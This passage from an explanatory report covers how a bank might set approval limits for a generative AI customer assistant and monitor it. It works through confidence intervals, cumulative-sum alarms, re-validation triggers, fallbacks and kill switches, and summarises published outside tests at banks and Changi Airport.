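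There is no standard threshold for firms to adopt. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), an outside firm that tested the public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport found no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust" performance, so the airport and the testers had to rely on internal expectations. (The foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency.) In October 2025, the PRA said that British firms' policies mostly set no quantitative limits for monitoring, and suggested that firms define their risk appetite before they deploy AI models.

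One starting point for setting an approval limit is the performance of the staff who do the job now. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, argues that an AI system should count as a success if it is as good as people in similar roles. He heads an association of model risk managers and a company that sells AI monitoring. A bank may reasonably want a stricter limit, because one flaw in an AI assistant can affect thousands of customers, while a misinformed employee affects only the people she talks to.

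The limit should apply to the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, not to the estimate. Otherwise, a bank could pass a bad assistant that got lucky on a small test. If 3% of replies are bad in a test with 200 questions, the upper end of the interval is 6.4% and the assistant fails a 5% limit. With the same rate on 500 questions, the upper end is 4.9% and the assistant passes.

### The same results in two uses

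Suppose the invented bank is considering whether to let the assistant answer customers directly or have it draft replies that an employee checks before sending. For both uses, the bank limits the share of bad replies that reach customers to 7% for card questions, 5% for mortgage rules and 2% for missed mortgage payments, where a mistake could lead to someone losing their home.

The validators already have results for 200 questions from each cluster. For the drafting use, they also need to know how many bad drafts employees catch, so they plant 100 bad drafts among ordinary ones. Employees catch 70. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 60%, so the validators assume that up to 40% of bad drafts get through:

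| Cluster | Limit | Bad replies in the test | Direct answers: upper end | Staff drafts: upper end after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card fees | 7% | 2% | 5.0% (pass) | 2.0% (pass) |
| Card payments and disputes | 7% | 3% | 6.4% (pass) | 2.6% (pass) |
| Mortgage rules | 5% | 6% | 10.2% (fail) | 4.1% (pass) |
| Missed mortgage payments | 2% | 20% | 26.1% (fail) | 10.4% (fail) |

The bank therefore approves direct answers only for card questions, and the software sends mortgage questions to staff. The bank also approves drafting for mortgage rules, but it refuses both uses for missed mortgage payments because employees would have to catch at least 92% of the bad drafts to meet the limit.

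The assistant also has to meet limits for toxic content and bias. Employee review is a good reason to relax the limit on toxic drafts, since an employee can spot an insult. But the employee sees one customer's draft at a time and can't tell whether a customer with a different name would have received a better one, so review is a poor reason to relax the limit on bias.

AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the Singapore bank UOB rated the risk of bias in a staff chatbot as low to medium, partly because of human review, and that its outside tester didn't test for bias. The risk may have been small, since the chatbot answered questions about companies' public reports, but human review was unlikely to reveal any bias.

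### Monitoring the approved assistant

At approval, the bank records the exact version of every component: the foundation model, the instructions, the document library, the search program, the guardrails and the automated scorer. It also stores the assistant's replies to a fixed set of 500 test questions. Without these records, nobody could tell which of several changes caused a later drop in quality.

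The bank then reruns the 500 questions whenever a component changes. It should also run them every week, because vendors can change a model without announcing it. Grading 500 replies costs about $20 at the prices Yang and colleagues reported for two automated judges.

A fixed test set can't show how the assistant handles questions that customers have only just started asking, so the bank also samples live conversations. Suppose the scorer grades 625 random replies to card questions each week. It flags about 42, which employees check in under an hour and a half. At the error rates measured before approval, they should confirm that about 12 of those are bad.

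The weekly count will vary by chance. If the bank reacted to every count above 12, it would investigate constantly, but if it waited for one terrible week, it could miss a slow decline. A cumulative sum, a standard tool in factory quality control, avoids both problems:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of bad replies in week t, and k is the expected number plus a margin, in this case 12 + 3 = 15. The sum grows when counts stay above 15 and shrinks towards zero when they don't. The bank raises an alarm when it passes 10:

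| Week | Bad replies confirmed | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 19 | 9 |
| 5 | 19 | 13 (alarm) |

A count of 19 or more would occur by chance about one week in 27, so no single week here is alarming. But four high weeks in a row are very unlikely unless something has changed. If nothing changes, this rule gives a false alarm roughly once in nine years.

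The bank should investigate a rare and serious failure after one confirmed case, rather than wait for a running total of failures to build up. Examples include a slur or a reply assuring a customer that she can skip a mortgage payment.

### When small changes add up

Because small edits add up, the bank should compare each new set of test replies with the set stored at approval, not with the previous version's. If each edit changes the meaning of a different 2% of replies, and the bank re-validates the assistant once more than 10% differ from the approved set, the sixth edit triggers re-validation.

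Improvements count as changes too, because the validators haven't examined the new replies. The bank also has to run the approved version twice to see how many replies differ through random sampling alone, and set its trigger well above that number.

The PRA's principles include a similar idea for models that recalibrate themselves. As KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) describes it, firms should assess the sum of the changes over a sufficiently long period. The PRA has since suggested that firms define clear, quantitative triggers for re-validation and link them to their risk appetite. For the assistant, these might be:

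| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A policy document changes | Re-run the questions that depend on it, plus 100 others |
| The bank edits the instructions, search program or guardrails | Re-run all 500 questions before release |
| The vendor replaces the foundation model | Validate the assistant again |
| The scorer changes | Score stored replies with both versions and collect new human labels |
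| More than 10% of replies differ in meaning from the approved ones | Validate the assistant again |
| The cumulative sum passes 10 | Find the cause, and restrict the assistant until someone has fixed it |
| The bank adds a product, a language or a new group of users | Validate the new use |

### How often to check

The PRA told 21 firms in two sessions, on October 20 and 22, 2025, that it considers current monitoring of AI models too infrequent, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). For example, it said checks every six months may not show whether a model that recalibrates itself is still performing as expected and within the firm's risk appetite.

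The example concerns AI and machine learning in general, but the assistant's figures support it. The assistant answers about 33,600 card questions a month, and about 2.4% of its replies are bad. If that rate doubled the day after a six-monthly check, customers would receive about 4,800 extra bad replies before the next check. The weekly sample would usually trigger an alarm within two weeks, after fewer than 400 extra bad replies.

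Karolos Korkas, head of algorithmic trading model risk at Nomura, said his team might need "more real-time monitoring" because algorithms operate continuously (WatersTechnology's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*). For the assistant, real-time monitoring makes most sense for severe failures, since a weekly count requires a week's data.

### Fallbacks and kill switches

An alarm is useful only if the bank can act on it. The PRA suggests a fallback model, a kill switch that turns the system off at once, and a challenger, which is an alternative model that runs alongside the main one. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework for examiners also mentions testing how a bank would suspend a system and continue without it.

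Breeden warns that a bank with no fallback will keep using a system it knows is malfunctioning, because switching it off costs too much. He wants regulators to consider requiring a fallback or a challenger for language models.

If staff had to take over from the assistant, the card questions alone would occupy about 19 full-time employees, at five minutes per question. Breeden points out that such people have to be trained and available when the assistant fails, and few banks have that many to spare. The bank's search page, which shows customers passages from the policy documents, could take over immediately. Breeden recommends using a fallback model for a very small share of tasks all the time, so that the bank knows the fallback works. If the bank showed the search page to 1% of customers with card questions, about 340 a month, roughly 50 more of them would get a poor answer than with the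 assistant.

The search page gives an unacceptable result for 18% of card questions, so switching to it because the assistant's rate had risen from 2.4% to 5% would make the service worse. In that case, the bank should first try restoring an earlier version of whatever changed, if the vendor still offers it. The kill switch is for failures that do more harm than an unhelpful page, such as false promises about fees. The bank should decide in advance who may use the switch, including at night, and practise using it.

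### Whether monitoring should replace validation

Breeden argues that continuous monitoring should replace pre-launch validation as the main control on language models, though he still calls validation "critical". Validators test a system on one date, but customers later ask things no validator thought of.

One of his reasons is that language models continuously learn from new data, which is wrong for most vendors' models. His conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the assistant and its customers' questions can change in other ways.

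He also thinks banks put too much faith in people watching for errors, and he cites three findings from psychology:

- **Vigilance decrement.** People get worse at detecting problems the longer they watch for them. Breeden cites a 1984 review of research on air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, which found a steeper decline under heavy workloads.
- **The prevalence effect.** People are more likely to miss a target if it is rare. This was true of newly trained airport screeners, and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts found fewer of the defects when defects were less common.
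- **Automation bias.** People stop checking a system that is usually right. Breeden's examples are clinicians who accept a computer's recommendations and drivers who stop paying attention when the car assists them.

The prevalence effect is a reason to doubt the invented bank's 70% catch rate, although none of these examples involved bank employees checking an AI's drafts, and editing a letter is more active than watching a screen. If the validators mixed the 100 planted drafts with 400 ordinary ones, more than one draft in five was bad, compared with about one in 32 in normal work. Employees would probably catch a smaller share in normal work. A better test would plant one bad draft in every 100 over 10,000 drafts, a little more than a week's work, with software that stops the planted drafts from reaching customers.

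Breeden's alternative is to use a language model as the monitor. People write a list of statements that must be true of any acceptable message, such as "the reply does not promise a fee waiver". The model checks a sample of messages against the list and sends the questionable ones to a person. In a shorter article, *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services* (2025), he adds that the same monitor can grade human agents, which gives the bank directly comparable error rates.

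This works well for common errors. In the weekly sample, 12 of the 42 flagged replies are bad, so the reviewers have good reason to stay alert. It works less well for rare errors, such as telling a customer she can skip a mortgage payment. Only about one in 200 flags would be correct, so the reviewers would again be searching for something they hardly ever see. Breeden doesn't report how many bad messages his monitor misses.

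An employee who checks a draft can stop a mistake before the customer reads it, whereas an automated monitor that samples sent messages finds it afterwards. Employees may also notice a kind of failure that nobody had listed. The bank should therefore keep human review for drafts, measure how well that review works, and use automated monitoring for replies that no employee sees.

The bank still needs to test before launch, even with both kinds of monitoring. If it had launched the assistant for all questions without testing, customers who had missed mortgage payments would have received about 18 bad replies a week. A random sample of 625 replies would have included about one of them. The validators found the problem before launch because they chose 200 questions about missed payments. Counterfactual bias tests also need pairs of identical questions under different names, which real customers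 don't send. Validation also provides the expected count of 12 bad replies a week, which the bank needs as a baseline for its alarm.

### What outside testers found and what it cost

Few banks publish test results for their AI systems. The largest organised set of outside tests is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the methods but not the results, which the organisers didn't ask to see. Inaccurate output was the most commonly tested risk, in 15 of the 17 cases. Thirteen participants struggled to find or generate suitable test data. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases.

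Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, but the two bank cases with published figures took far more:

| System | Amount tested | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Chartered: drafts emails to wealthy clients for staff to review | Invented client profiles, including unusual ones | About 620 hours |
| UOB: answers staff questions | Questions about 10 public documents | About 600 hours |
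| Changi Airport: answers the public (hostile testing only) | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer |
| Unique: helps with investment research | About 200 samples | About 76 hours |

The figures for Unique, a software company, come from its own page, *AI Verify Foundation*. Nearly all the cost was people's time. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) reports that Standard Chartered spent a few hundred dollars on using language models. At an assumed $150 an hour, the work would have cost $93,000. Contracts and internal risk reviews also took considerable time before testing could start.

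Even paid testing doesn't always cover the real system. UOB's testers couldn't use the bank's actual prompts, for confidentiality reasons, and worked on a copy outside the live environment. The foundation acknowledges in its account that the results are only a proxy for the deployed tool's performance.

A bank should also check testers' statistics. In an essay in the pilot's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, recommends about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000.

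The accounting firm PwC tested a general AI assistant for staff at the British bank Virgin Money. PwC's *Virgin Money's testing GenAI transformation* (2025) reports that the team examined 1,464 outputs over five weeks and that accuracy rose from 40% to 85% with better prompting. PwC's *Testing the untestable* adds that the error rate was around 60% when questions didn't refer to specific documents. Some invented statements exceeded the bank's risk tolerance, so the bank added controls before the roll-out. This is an example of approval with limits, although the account comes from the firm that sold the testing. An assistant that is wrong 15% of the time may still help trained staff who check its work, but it would be unsuitable for answering customers directly.

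Berry, the conversational AI that answers customers of Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, is the published case closest to the invented assistant. A public research institute evaluated it inside the bank's own systems, without seeing customers' conversations. Chronicle.lu's *LIST, BIL Conclude Evaluation of AI Customer Service Tools* (2026) reports that the institute found no significant discrimination, a consistently professional tone and strong safeguards against hostile users in several languages. The announcement gives no sample sizes or failure rates, so another bank can't tell how large a gap between groups had to be for the tests to detect it.

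More evidence may come from Britain, where a second group of firms began working with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in April 2026 to test AI systems in live use. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.
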